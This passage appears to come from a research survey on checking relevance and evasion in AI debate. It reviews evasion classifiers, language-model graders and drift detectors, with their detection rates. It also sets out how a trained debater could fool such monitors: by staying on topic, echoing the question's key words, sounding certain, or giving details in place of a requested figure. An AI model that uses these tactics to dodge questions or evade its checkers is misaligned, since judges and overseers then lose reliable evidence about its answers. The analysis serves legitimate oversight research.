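*KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Sage and Greco, 2026) reports how well annotators separated each pair of broad labels. They almost never confused clear replies with clear non-replies (0.97). They had more trouble separating ambivalent replies from clear non-replies (0.71), and the most trouble separating ambivalent replies from clear replies (0.65). A debater who wants to evade a question will probably give an ambivalent reply that could pass for a clear one, because Bob can quote an open refusal.

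### Scores in the contest

Teams competed on a measure called macro-F1. A system's precision on a label is the share of its uses of that label that are correct. Its recall is the share of the answers deserving the label that it finds, which is its detection rate for that label. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. About 59% of answers in the training data are ambivalent. A system that called every answer ambivalent would be right 59% of the time on such data, but its macro-F1 would be only 25 out of 100.

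Turk and colleagues gave 27 labelled examples to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B, had each model label every answer, and took a majority vote. They scored 80 on the three broad labels, ranking ninth out of 41, and 59 on the nine narrow ones, ranking third out of 33. The team TeleAI came first on both, with scores of 89 and 68.

TeleAI's system assigned each answer one of nine labels in stages. It first separated the three kinds of clear non-reply from everything else and recorded its confidence. If its confidence in a non-reply was low, it checked the answer again using examples that showed the difference between easily confused labels. It then divided the remaining answers among the other six labels. TeleAI derived the broad labels from the narrow ones.

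Other teams' results are mixed on whether considering the narrow labels first helps a model predict the broad ones. When Turk and colleagues added the narrow definitions to GPT-5's instructions, its score on the broad labels rose from 64.4 to 71.5 on the public test set. Some of this gain may come from correcting the original instructions, which listed ignoring the question as a clear non-reply. The contest counts dodging as ambivalent, and dodges make up about a fifth of the training data. Sage and Greco trained RoBERTa-large both ways and found almost no difference, with a score of 65.8 for predicting the broad labels directly and 66.1 for deriving them from the narrow ones.

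In the first version of their overview, Thomas and colleagues reported that TeleAI had only matched the organisers' baseline, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, on the nine narrow labels. Tran and Dinh give the organisers' revised baselines as 82 for the broad labels and 57 for the narrow ones, so TeleAI beat them by 7 and 11 points.

The scores on the nine labels are still generous, because SemEval counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of three annotators' labels. If one annotator calls an answer general, another calls it implicit and the third calls it a deflection, all three labels count as correct. A debate judge deciding whether Alice answered Bob can't accept all three, because an implicit answer contains the information Bob asked for and a deflection doesn't.

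### Encoders and prompted models

Some teams trained encoders, which are fairly small models such as BERT and RoBERTa, on labelled examples to output a label directly. Others prompted large language models with instructions and sometimes a few examples. Prompting did better, especially on the narrow labels. Thomas and colleagues report that the best system built only from encoders used a complicated mix of techniques and scored 81 on the broad labels but about 50 on the narrow ones.

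Turk and colleagues tried both approaches on the broad labels. On the public test set, their best single encoder scored 65.1 and a vote among eight encoders scored 70.5. Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 71.9, and the vote among three language models scored 78.1.

The choice of test set can change which approach looks better, though. On the public set, Sage and Greco's RoBERTa-large beat GPT-5.2, which had instructions but no examples, by 66.1 to 62.6. On the hidden set, GPT-5.2 beat their combination of five copies of RoBERTa-large by 74 to 72. Both approaches scored much higher on the hidden set, which suggests that its answers were easier to classify or had a different mix of labels.

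Long answers are a problem for most encoders, which read only about 512 tokens (pieces of words) at a time. About 30% of the training pairs are longer than that. In an example from *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, an interviewer asks how something changes "Finland's place in the world", and the answer opens with the context of an earlier remark. A system that reads only the opening can't tell whether the speaker goes on to address the question. The SG-UniBuc-NLP team split long answers into chunks. Turk and colleagues tried Longformer, an encoder designed for long texts, but it scored only 64.3.

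Turk and colleagues also showed the systems everything the interviewer had asked, along with the single question they had to assess. This raised the language models' average score by 4.7 points and lowered the encoders' by 2.4. A checker for debate would often need earlier turns to work out what Bob is asking, so prompted language models look like the better choice.

### Dodges that look like answers

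The most worrying result for debate is that Tran and Dinh's best system on the public test set found only 19% of the dodges. The system was Grok 4 Fast, which reasoned through each case before choosing a label. When it labeled an answer a dodge, it was right 83% of the time, but it missed so many that a debater could usually ignore a question without being caught.

When Grok missed a dodge, it labeled the answer implicit 26% of the time, general 22% and a deflection 20%. Mistaking a dodge for a deflection would do little harm in a debate, because Alice hasn't answered the question in either case. Labeling it implicit would be worse, because that credits her with an answer she didn't give.

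Grok also labelled 42% of implicit answers as explicit. Tran and Dinh suggest that it often treated staying on topic as enough evidence that an answer was direct, which would mean it confused topical relevance with probative relevance. They also think step-by-step reasoning can lead a model to find a specific meaning in vague language, much as a generous judge might.

They propose a second check on whether the answer keeps the question's main subject and gives the requested information. The information requirement is the useful part, because Alice can easily repeat "the floating cube" and "its own weight of water" without saying whether one pushes aside more than the other.

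Open refusals are much easier to identify than the difference between clear and ambivalent replies. Turk and colleagues' three language models found 20 of the 23 clear non-replies in the public test set, but confused clear and ambivalent replies 48 times. Their encoders found 16 of the 23 and confused clear and ambivalent replies 59 times. In *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering*, an older model, ChatGPT-3.5, found only 27% of the clear non-replies, so newer models have probably improved a lot at this.

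Some of the narrow labels are too rare to support firm conclusions. Grok identified every request for clarification but had an F1 of only 12.5 on partial answers, which make up 2.3% of the training data. Sage and Greco warn that a few predictions on rare labels can noticeably change a system's macro-F1.

### Evasion by company executives

*EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses three labels for answers given in earnings calls, where analysts question a company's executives about its results. A direct answer fully addresses the core of the question, an intermediate answer gives related information but avoids what the analyst asked, and a fully evasive answer ignores the question or refuses to answer it. In one intermediate answer, a manager who was supposed to discuss joint ventures and acquisitions talked about the company's strong balance sheet. Ma and colleagues first tried five labels,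 but annotators agreed too little (kappa below 0.5).

Ma and colleagues drew their examples from calls held between 2002 and 2022 and used language models to produce the training labels. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash labelled each answer independently. When they disagreed, those two models and GPT-5.2 voted on which label was better. In these disputed cases, Opus chose "direct" 53% of the time, GPT-5.2 chose "intermediate" 57% of the time, and Gemini chose "fully evasive" more often than the other two did. The order of the two labels also affected which one a model chose, so Ma and colleagues randomised it.

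Eva-4B is a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 84,000 labelled answers and tested on 1,000 answers that a person had labelled. A second person labelled 100 of these and agreed with the first on 89, for a kappa of 0.835. Ten of the 11 disagreements involved the intermediate label.

| Model | F1, fully evasive | F1, intermediate | F1, direct | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva-4B | 92.4 | 80.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
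| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 78.3 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5 | 79.3 | 82.4 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.2 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 80.9 |

The top three scores are too close to rank with only 1,000 test answers. Eva-4B scored 34.3 before its training, so a small model can learn this task from larger ones. A checker that small would take little compute to run on every turn of a debate. These scores are hard to compare with the political ones because the labels differ and EvasionBench's test set has equal numbers of answers with each label.

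In 52% of its 152 errors, Eva-4B called a direct answer intermediate, typically because the executive hedged. For instance, an analyst asked whether something was still expected to occur, and the executive said, "We do expect it to occur soon." The human annotator counted this as direct, but Eva-4B didn't. In debate, this mistake would hurt an honest debater who admits some uncertainty, while Alice could avoid it by sounding sure of herself.

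Eva-4B also misclassified some answers to questions such as "how much" or "what percentage". Executives sometimes listed specific actions without giving a number, and Eva-4B classified these answers as direct because they were so specific. If Bob asks how much water the cube pushes aside, Alice could describe in detail how the ice, the bubble and the surface of the water affect one another. She would sound informative without giving a figure that Bob could compare with the cube's weight.

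Other models shared many of Eva-4B's errors. For 34% of the answers that Eva-4B got wrong, five or six of the top models chose the wrong label, and only 10.5% of its errors were unique to it. Ma and colleagues think the shared errors are often genuinely ambiguous cases. They don't report whether the other models made the "how much" mistake. The overlap means that a vote among several models would still leave many errors.

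We can use these figures to estimate how a checker would perform if it flagged every answer that Eva-4B didn't call direct. It would wrongly flag about 79 of the test set's roughly 333 direct answers, which Eva-4B called intermediate, for a false alarm rate of about 24%. Eva-4B's F1 on direct answers implies that the checker would miss about 30 of the other 667 answers, for a detection rate of about 95%.

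Most of the checker's flags could still be wrong, because evasion is uncommon. Ma and colleagues cite an estimate that about 11% of analysts' questions get non-answers. If 100 out of 1,000 debate replies were evasive, the checker would flag about 95 of them, along with about 215 of the 900 direct ones, so more than two thirds of its flags would be wrong. It could flag only fully evasive answers, which Eva-4B recognises well, but then Alice could give intermediate ones without being flagged. A sensible compromise might be for Bob or the judge to recheck flagged answers, with no automatic penalty.

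### Would these classifiers work on debates?

No published work seems to test these classifiers on AI debate transcripts. The closest work tests language-model graders on debates. Ma and colleagues leave other settings, such as political interviews and legal depositions, to future research. Thomas and colleagues warn that systems built for presidential interviews may not transfer even to parliamentary debates.

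There is little evidence on transfer, and it isn't encouraging. Sage and Greco trained encoders on questions and answers from earnings calls before training them on the presidential interviews. This produced no consistent improvement and made training less stable. The test is weak, since it used small models and the two datasets had different labels, but presidents are probably more like executives than like AI debaters, so transfer to AI debates may be harder.

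One obstacle is that each interview question is paired with its own answer, while a debater may have to address several points in one turn. Length may not matter much in short debates, since answers in EvasionBench's test set average 131 words and Carro and colleagues limited their debaters to 100 words a turn. But Alice can use those 100 words to answer two of Bob's objections, skip a third and raise one of her own. In debates with longer turns, she can hide the omission among more text.

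A checker would have to list Bob's points, turn his objections into questions, and find the part of Alice's reply that addresses each one. People checked this kind of splitting for the political dataset, but an automatic checker would have to do it without human review. If it missed one of Bob's points, it wouldn't notice if Alice failed to answer that point.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would measure only local relevance, so someone would still have to check that Bob's question mattered.

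The presidents and executives also weren't trying to fool a classifier. If training penalised evasion, a debater would have a reason to learn how to fool one, and the classifier's known errors suggest some ways it might try first. It could stay on topic, repeat the key words of the question and sound certain. When Bob asked for a number, it could give other specific details instead. A classifier that caught most evasive answers from executives might then catch very few from the debater, so its score on a fixed set of transcripts would be weak evidence of how well it would work in training.

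These classifiers would work better on cross-examination than on open debate, because each copy of Alice answers a single short question and the checker has little text to split into parts. If the classifier's mistakes depend on small differences in wording, using answers from several copies may average them out, but the copies could all be evasive in the same way.

A developer could test this fairly cheaply by having physicists label a few hundred such answers and measuring the classifier's detection and false alarm rates. The developer could then train the debater against the classifier, have the physicists label a fresh set of answers, and see how far the detection rate had fallen.

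## Scoring debate replies with language models

A developer could show a general-purpose language model the debate so far and ask whether the latest reply is relevant, instead of training a classifier on interviews. This needs little or no training data, and it doesn't depend on AI debaters evading questions the way politicians do. The most direct evidence of how well it works comes from a 2025 contest to reproduce human labels of debate replies with language models.

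### The Touché debates

Touché is a yearly series of contests for software that works with arguments. Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of Touché 2025*, describe a task for systems that argue against their users, so that people can practise debating or examine their own opinions. In the contest, a second program simulated the user and opened with a claim such as "School uniforms are a good thing", which the system attacked. The simulated user then attacked the system's reply, and the two continued in turn until the system had replied five times. The rules on Touché's web page for the task, *Retrieval-Augmented Debating 2025*, limited each reply to 60 words and required the system to base it on a collection of about 300,000 arguments.

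Eight systems each debated 100 claims, which produced 4,000 replies. Six were large commercial models that a team from Georgia Tech had given the same instructions. The seventh was a small Llama model. The organisers supplied the eighth, which searched the collection by keyword for a counterargument and copied it unchanged.

Human experts then judged every reply in a random sample of 20 debates. They answered one yes-or-no question for each of Grice's four maxims:

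- **Quantity:** does the reply contain at least one argument, and no more than one attack and one defence?
- **Quality:** does it follow from the arguments that the system retrieved?
- **Relation:** does it fit the conversation and take a stance contrary to the user's?
- **Manner:** is it clear and precise?

The relation question is the one about relevance, but it's looser than the tests a debate needs because it doesn't cover whether the reply addresses the user's last point. Alice's reply about Antarctica concerns melting ice and sounds like a disagreement with Bob, so an expert could reasonably answer "yes".

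### What an F1 of 0.90 hides

Two teams entered 13 graders. The six from Georgia Tech used Claude, Gemini and GPT models to score each reply from 0 to 1 on all four maxims at once. Their F1 on relation was 0.88 to 0.90, only slightly above the 0.87 scored by the organisers' baseline, which labels every reply relevant.

The F1 in this contest measures only how well a grader identifies relevant replies. We need the grader's precision and recall to work out how many irrelevant replies it caught. The baseline passes everything, so its precision of 0.78 is the share of replies that people called relevant. At that rate, 780 of 1,000 replies would be relevant and 220 irrelevant.

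Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 0.99, so it passed 772 of the 780 relevant replies. Its precision was 0.81, which means that those 772 made up 81% of everything it passed, or 953 replies in all. The other 181 were irrelevant. It therefore caught 39 of the 220 irrelevant replies, or about 18%. In general, if p is the share of relevant replies, P is the precision and R is the recall:

detection rate = 1 − (p × R × (1 − P)) ÷ (P × (1 − p))

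Here are the results for the six large models and one of the small ones:

| Grader | F1 on relation | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline that passes everything | 0.87 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 18% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 23% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 24% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 33% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 34% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.88 | 44% | 10% |
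| Llama 3.1 8B with worked examples | 0.81 | 60% | 25% |

The detection and false alarm rates are approximate because they are calculated from figures that Kiesel and colleagues rounded to two decimals. From rounding alone, the detection rate could be anywhere from 12% to 23% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 39% to 48% for Claude Opus 4. Even so, every large model missed more than half of the irrelevant replies.

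F1 is also a poor guide to which grader to use. The two graders with the highest detection rates in the table have F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.81, and the second score is lower than that of a baseline that marks every reply relevant. If we calculate F1 for the irrelevant replies instead, the baseline gets 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash gets about 0.29, and Claude Opus 4 and the Llama grader both get about 0.49. This version of F1 is more useful for catching dodges, because irrelevant replies are usually the minority and have little effect on ordinary F1.

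The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may well do better. The low detection rates also come from only one team's instructions to the models. Since the models gave scores between 0 and 1, a developer could raise the cut-off for passing a reply. This would catch more irrelevant replies but also wrongly flag more relevant ones. As with the evasion classifiers, false alarms do less harm if a flag only prompts the judge to recheck the reply.

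A model that wrote relevant replies wasn't necessarily good at spotting irrelevant ones. People judged 94% of Claude Sonnet 4's replies relevant, the highest share of any system, but when grading, it caught only about a third of the irrelevant replies.

### Relevance or just style?

These detection rates may overstate the graders' ability, because the eight systems' replies differed so much. People called only 32% of the keyword system's replies relevant, compared with 74% to 94% for the language models. The eight percentages average 78%, which matches the share of all labelled replies that people called relevant, so each system probably contributed about equally to the sample. If so, the keyword system wrote about 38% of the irrelevant replies.

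Without assessing relevance, a grader that can distinguish sentences copied from a database from those written by a language model could flag every reply from the keyword system and pass all others. It would catch 38% of the irrelevant replies, wrongly flag 5% of the relevant ones, and get an F1 of 0.89. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which won the grading contest, got the same F1 on relation.

Some evidence suggests that real graders used a clue like this. Before the contest, the Georgia Tech team had its six models score the keyword system's replies in two short debates about whether television is good or bad. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) reports average relation scores between 0.12 and 0.30, so the same models that passed nearly everything in the contest could give copied text low scores. However, the trial covered only six replies, which may have deserved those scores.

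The Llama graders provide a stronger test. In *SINAI at Touché*, Vallecillo-Rodríguez, Martín-Valdivia and Montejo-Ráez (2025) tried several ways of instructing Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card. Some versions only asked the question. Others first showed the model one relevant and one irrelevant reply. The most elaborate gave it up to five replies of each kind, asked it to explain why people had labelled them that way, and then had it use that explanation to grade new replies. The Llama grader in the table used three replies of each kind.

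The team developed these graders on the contest's training debates, in which a single basic system wrote every reply, so style was a much weaker clue to relevance. Vallecillo-Rodríguez and colleagues measured macro recall, the average of the share of relevant replies that a grader passes and the share of irrelevant replies that it catches. Random guessing gives 0.5. The Llama grader from the table scored 0.506 on 476 training replies, no better than guessing. On the contest replies, its macro recall comes to about 0.68. The version that just asked the question scored 0.524 on the training replies and about 0.63 on the contest replies.

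The simulated users in the contest also followed a wider range of strategies than the one in the training debates, so style may not explain the whole difference. But the result is discouraging for AI debate, because both debaters are often copies of one model, and a grader that depends on recognising a clumsy author could not tell their replies apart.

A fairer test of whether a grader can match an answer to an objection would keep the author and topic fixed. A developer could shuffle a debater's own replies, so that its answer to the third objection appears after the first. Most of the shuffled replies would not address the objection they follow, but they would still sound like the originals. The developer would need people to check the results, since some replies would also fit in their new place. The test would cover only local relevance.

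### Six graders and the flat Earth

In an example from Miyaguchi and Johnston, the simulated user opened by claiming that the Earth isn't flat, so the system had to argue that it is. When the user mentioned photographs from space, GPT-4.1 replied that some people don't consider flat images definitive proof. It then added that measurements by ships and aircraft, and the different stars visible from the two hemispheres, also show that the Earth is round.

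The human annotators failed this reply on all four maxims because it argues for the user's side, but all six large models, including GPT-4.1 itself, passed it on all four.

This could easily happen because the reply has the form of a counterargument. It opens with an objection, responds to the user's point about photographs, gives evidence, and stays polite. A grader also has to identify which side the evidence supports, and five of the six did this no better than the model that wrote the reply.

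Miyaguchi and Johnston suggest that graders using broad criteria can agree on how plausible a reply sounds without checking the same thing. They recommend splitting up the quality maxim, on which the graders did worst. The relation maxim is also too broad, and a developer could split it by asking which answer the reply supports and, separately, whether it addresses the opponent's last point. The first question is simple enough that a model would probably have caught the flat-Earth reply.

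The two questions also matter because the flat-Earth reply fails only under the rules of this contest. In an AI debate, a debater who drops a false claim and argues for the truth has made a concession, which is about the most useful thing it can do. If Alice says, "You're right, the cube pushes aside exactly its own weight of water," she is no longer opposing Bob, so she fails the relation question. A debate checker should record that she conceded and not penalise her for irrelevance.

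### Why a panel of graders adds little

Combining several graders may make up for one grader's misses, depending on how the graders vote and whether they miss the same replies.

Suppose a panel has three graders that each catch 30% of irrelevant replies and wrongly flag 5% of relevant ones, and their errors are independent. If the panel flags a reply only when at least two graders object, it catches about 22% of irrelevant replies, which is worse than a single grader, because each grader misses most of them. If it flags a reply when any grader objects, it catches 66%, but it also wrongly flags 14% of relevant replies. The improvement in catch rate disappears if the graders always agree, because the panel then catches 30% under either rule.

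The contest's graders largely agreed. Miyaguchi and Johnston correlated each pair's scores over the 4,000 replies, averaging across the four maxims. The correlation was 0.844 between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.772 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On quantity, quality and relation, correlations among the six large models mostly ranged from about 0.65 to 0.91, even between models from different companies.

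The six graders' scores were highly correlated, but the graders let most irrelevant replies through, so many of their shared verdicts must have been wrong. A developer therefore learns little more when all six approve a reply than when one does. High correlation isn't a fault in itself, because perfect graders would agree completely.

Miyaguchi and Johnston also tried giving more weight to the more accurate graders on the panel. They estimated each grader's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the graders. This method doesn't need human labels, which makes it attractive for debates that people can't judge. With only the six large models on the panel, it ranked the eight debating systems exactly as a plain average of the scores did, because the graders agreed so closely.

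Adding seven Llama graders changed the rankings a little. Their scores correlated only weakly with those of the large models (0.17 to 0.27) and with one another (0.15 to 0.29). This makes them less redundant, but it doesn't show that they identified irrelevant replies the other graders missed, because random scores would also be uncorrelated with the rest.

The method's accuracy estimates also matched the official results only moderately. On relation, the rank correlation between a grader's estimated accuracy and its official F1 was 0.50, rising to 0.58 when Miyaguchi and Johnston specified which graders came from the same family. Even the higher correlation is weak reassurance, because F1 is a poor measure of how many irrelevant replies a grader caught. A method that infers accuracy from agreement will tend to overrate graders that share a mistake, and it cannot detect the mistake without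 some human labels.

A sensible panel for AI debate would use graders from different model families and exclude the debaters' own. The developer would also need to compare the graders' errors on labelled replies, because the correlation between their scores doesn't show whether they miss the same evasive replies. Variety may still not be enough, since models from three companies passed the flat-Earth reply.

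### Relevance to the topic

*InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores debaters on six qualities, drawing on earlier taxonomies of argument quality, including one by Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017). One of the six is topic relevance, or whether an argument "directly aligns with and addresses the debate topic". A language model scores each debater from 0 to 1 in every round, and the final score is the average.

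This measures whether Alice is still talking about the ice cube but not whether she answered Bob, so her remark that ice is less dense than water should score well. Averaging across rounds also makes isolated lapses hard to see. In a three-round debate, one irrelevant reply can lower a debater's score by at most a third of a point, even if it was a reply to the question that would have decided the debate.

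Wang and colleagues compared their scores with people's. Three annotators with master's degrees and debating experience rated both sides in 100 debates, all written by one version of Llama 8B. The topic relevance score had a correlation of 0.428 with human judgement, so it accounts for about 18% of the variation. The combined score for all six qualities had a correlation of 0.643. It isn't clear whether the comparison for topic relevance used the annotators' ratings of relevance or their overall ratings. If it used overall ratings, the correlation is weak evidence of whether the scoring model recognises relevance, since a debater can stay relevant and still argue badly.

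### Engaging with a specific error

*Beyond Answer Sharing* comes closer to what a debate needs. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) study a cooperative kind of debate in which four copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. No copy has to defend a false answer, and no judge picks a winner. Bao and colleagues found that the copies often ignored each other's reasoning, so they added a step called TrueMAD. Before revising, each copy writes advice to each of the others about the recipient's answer.

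To check whether the copies then engaged with each other more, Bao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash grade replies from 1 to 10 on "rebuttal precision". To score high, a reply must address a specific argument, find the exact error in it, explain why it's wrong and show how the error affects the conclusion. Summaries and general agreement or disagreement score low.

This scale covers both kinds of relevance that matter in a debate. A reply is locally relevant if it finds an error in a specific argument, and also globally relevant if it shows how that error affects the conclusion. Bob's objection to the cube's exact weight would lose marks. But the scale suits objections better than answers. If Bob asks Alice a yes-or-no question and she says yes, she has answered directly without rebutting anything.

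The extra step raised rebuttal precision on all three of Bao and colleagues' question sets. The average rose from 3.16 to 3.82 on competition mathematics, from 3.86 to 4.86 on graduate-level science, and from 3.84 to 5.42 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The copies also answered more questions correctly.

Rebuttal precision probably doesn't explain the improvement in accuracy. Bao and colleagues also tested a version in which each copy uses a different reasoning strategy. On TruthfulQA, this raised rebuttal precision from 3.84 to 5.13, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Adding the advice step to that version raised accuracy to 81.5%, but raised rebuttal precision only to 5.24. Precise rebuttals may matter less than they seem to, or the grader may give high scores to replies that only look precise. It's hard to tell which, because Bao and colleagues report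 no comparison between DeepSeek's scores and human ratings. Having people who know the subject label fifty replies would be a first step towards finding out.

### Choosing the more relevant of two arguments

A grader can also compare two arguments directly, which avoids having to define each score or set a cut-off. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used this approach on 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. They first recorded which answer each of four models consistently gave when asked for its view, and treated this as the model's belief. Each model then argued both sides in debates.

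GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments written by four models. In each pair, the same model argued for and against its own belief about a question. GPT-5-chat chose the better argument on global relevance, and separately compared the two on clarity, use of evidence and how much they attacked the other side. It wasn't told which argument matched the debater's belief. For all four models, it more often chose the argument against the belief as more relevant.

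In the debates themselves, however, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was more likely to side with a model that was arguing for what it believed. So the arguments that scored higher on relevance were, on the whole, less persuasive. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief might lead a model to produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people, but say it's unclear whether the comparison holds for AI systems.

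We can't say whether the relevance grader or the debate judge was more accurate, because the questions have no agreed answers and no people took part in the judging. The comparison is also confounded because the two arguments in each pair always supported opposite answers. If GPT-5-chat favoured one answer, that preference could look like a judgement about relevance. A developer could avoid this by comparing two arguments for the same answer.

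Pairwise comparisons can rank arguments, but they can't check relevance on their own. If Alice dodges Bob's question in both candidate replies, the grader still has to call one more relevant.

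## Drift from the question over many turns

A debate can drift from its question even when each reply answers the one before it. Suppose Bob asks whether the floating cube pushes aside more than its own weight of water. Alice says it does, because the air in the bubble is under pressure and pushes outwards. Bob replies that the air is at ordinary pressure. Alice says water expands by about 9% as it freezes, which squeezes any air trapped inside. Bob says a small cube would crack before the pressure got very high. Alice answers that glacier ice holds compressed air for centuries without cracking, and Bob objects that glaciers form under deep snow.

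The debaters are now arguing about glaciers. Every reply is locally relevant, so a grader that compared each one with its target would pass them all. But the judge would learn nothing about the glass of water from settling the point, because a floating cube displaces its own weight of water whatever the pressure of the air inside it. Prakken's labels wouldn't reveal the problem either, since each attack puts its speaker back in the lead. The debate went wrong when Bob disputed the pressure instead of saying that it makes no difference.

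Alice might steer a debate this way on purpose, but two honest debaters could drift just as far.

### Falling scores in cooperative debates

In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) measured what they call problem drift in debates where no debater is assigned an answer to defend. Three copies of Llama 3.1 70B work together on a task, each with an expert role suited to the task. In each of seven turns, every copy writes a message and either accepts the current solution or proposes another, and then the copies vote. They always see the task, but they see only the previous turn of the discussion.

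Problem drift means that the group's answer gets worse. Let P be the answer's score, from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a perfect one. The change in round r is

FOCUS_r = P(answer after round r) − P(answer after round r − 1)

A debate has drifted if these changes add up to less than zero, and it recovers if the total later returns to zero or above. If the group has the right option after two rounds and switches to a wrong one in the third, FOCUS is −1 for that round. If the group switches back in the fifth, the debate has recovered.

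Becker and colleagues ran this on samples from ten sets of tasks, three times each:

| Task | Debates that drifted | Drifting debates that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing a sentence | 88.6% | 19.8% |
| Translating a sentence from German | 76.3% | 8.5% |
| Summarising a news article | 74.6% | 19.0% |
| Following exact instructions | 20.8% | 44.7% |
| Everyday moral questions | 15.5% | 45.4% |
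| Filling a blank using common sense | 14.9% | 39.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| Mixed academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 13.1% | 25.9% |
| Algebra word problems | 8.4% | 39.1% |
| Questions that need several steps of reasoning | 6.6% | 18.5% |

In the version published in March 2026, Becker and colleagues summarise the rates as 76–89% for generative tasks, which ask for free text, and 7–21% for high-complexity tasks. (The summarisation figure falls just below the first range.)

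The high rates for free text are probably due largely to the scoring. A multiple-choice score changes only if the group switches options, but a translation's score can fall when someone changes a single word. In one debate, the group first translated a German sentence as "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending." After some discussion, it replaced "statement" with "assertion" and "arrogant" with "presumptuous". Its score for matching the reference translation fell from 57 to 0, although both versions are reasonable and the debaters had stayed on topic.

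Problem drift therefore differs from irrelevance. A group's score will fall if it reasons badly, even about the right question. If the group instead spends three turns on an unrelated topic without changing its answer, FOCUS will stay at zero.

On the six multiple-choice sets, most of the 5,486 debates ended with the score they started with, while 411 got worse and 286 got better. These debates used Llama 3.1, which is an old model by now, and the one check on a newer model is hard to interpret. Becker and colleagues report that 59% of 355 debates with GPT-5-mini on MMLU-Pro got worse, but also that none kept a high score in every round, which seems odd for a model that good.

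### What experts saw in 170 drifting debates

Eight researchers in language technology read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and marked every fault they found. The most common was a lack of progress, such as repetition or going in circles, which appeared in 35% of excerpts. Low-quality feedback, including too much criticism or too much agreement, appeared in 26%, and a lack of clarity, including overanalysis, in 25%. Becker and colleagues think these faults are connected because debaters that have a good answer and nothing left to add start suggesting small changes, some of which do harm.

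Only one label refers to going off topic, and it also covers failing to follow instructions. The experts used it for 21% of excerpts. In Becker and colleagues' example, a biology question had four options and the group had correctly chosen B. One copy then proposed a "B-variant" with a slightly different mechanism, and the group adopted it. This wrong answer broke the rules of a multiple-choice question, but it still addressed the question. The share of excerpts that really went off topic may therefore be well below 21%.

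The experts would also have missed drift like that in the argument about glaciers, because each excerpt contained six messages, three from the turn where the score fell and three from the turn before. Only one expert read each excerpt, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed. In 29 cases the expert found none of the listed faults.

Becker and colleagues also tried a measure closer to relevance. They used a small language model to score how similar in meaning each turn's messages were to the task description, and recorded how the score changed from turn to turn. These changes had almost no correlation with FOCUS (0.024). They point out that a group may discuss parts of a problem separately and still combine them into the right answer. Bob's argument from the cube's weight would follow this pattern, since he has to talk about grams before he can say anything about the water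 level. A checker that flagged every move away from the question's wording would interrupt good arguments as well as bad ones.

### DRIFTJudge and DRIFTPolicy

Becker and colleagues built one tool to detect problem drift and another to correct it. They work together like this:

1. After each turn, DRIFTJudge receives the question, the group's previous answer and its current one. It is a 70-billion-parameter model that specialises in comparing answers, and it doesn't read the discussion.
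2. It chooses the better answer. If it prefers the earlier one, the turn counts as drift.
3. DRIFTPolicy then brings in a fourth model. Its prompt includes the two answers, a statement that the discussion is going badly, and the list of faults from the expert study.
4. The fourth model writes brief advice, and the debate continues.

On MMLU-Pro, DRIFTJudge detected 57% of the turns that drifted and wrongly flagged 8% of those that didn't. Only 15% of its flags were correct, because drift is rare in any single turn. These figures imply that about 24 turns in 1,000 drift. DRIFTJudge would detect 14 of them and wrongly flag about 78 others. Its overall accuracy was 91%, while a program that never flagged anything would score about 98%.

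The paper's best-known figure is that DRIFTPolicy mitigates 31% of drift cases. This is the reduction in drifting debates when the correct answers, rather than DRIFTJudge, determine when DRIFTPolicy steps in, so it measures how well the advice works when the drift is already known. The 31% is also higher than the counts for Llama suggest. Out of 373 debates on MMLU-Pro, an average of 49.0 drifted without help and 39.7 with DRIFTPolicy, a fall of 19%. The paper's conclusion attributes the 31% to "weaker agents", which may explain the gap. Deleting the bad turn and running it again did better than advice, with 35.7 drifting debates, a fall of 27%.

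The gains were small when DRIFTJudge determined the timing of interventions. Between the first turn and the seventh, Llama's accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points without intervention, 3.1 points with DRIFTPolicy, and 2.6 points with reruns. These differences could easily be noise, because accuracy after the first turn, before either method could have had any effect, already ranged from 59.0% to 63.3% across the three conditions. When the copies had to reach consensus instead of voting, accuracy fell more with either method than without intervention.

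### New arguments and repeated ones

Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, measures one kind of stalled progress, in which a later turn repeats an earlier argument in new words. Lai's debates are closer to AI debate because two sides oppose each other over eight turns, but the 71 motions come from university debating championships and have no correct answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debated each motion in six languages.

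Another language model split each turn into one to four claims. Lai then used an embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers, to compare each claim with all those from earlier turns:

repetition score of a turn = average, over its claims, of the highest similarity to any earlier claim

If Alice makes two claims and their closest earlier matches score 0.9 and 0.5, her turn scores 0.7.

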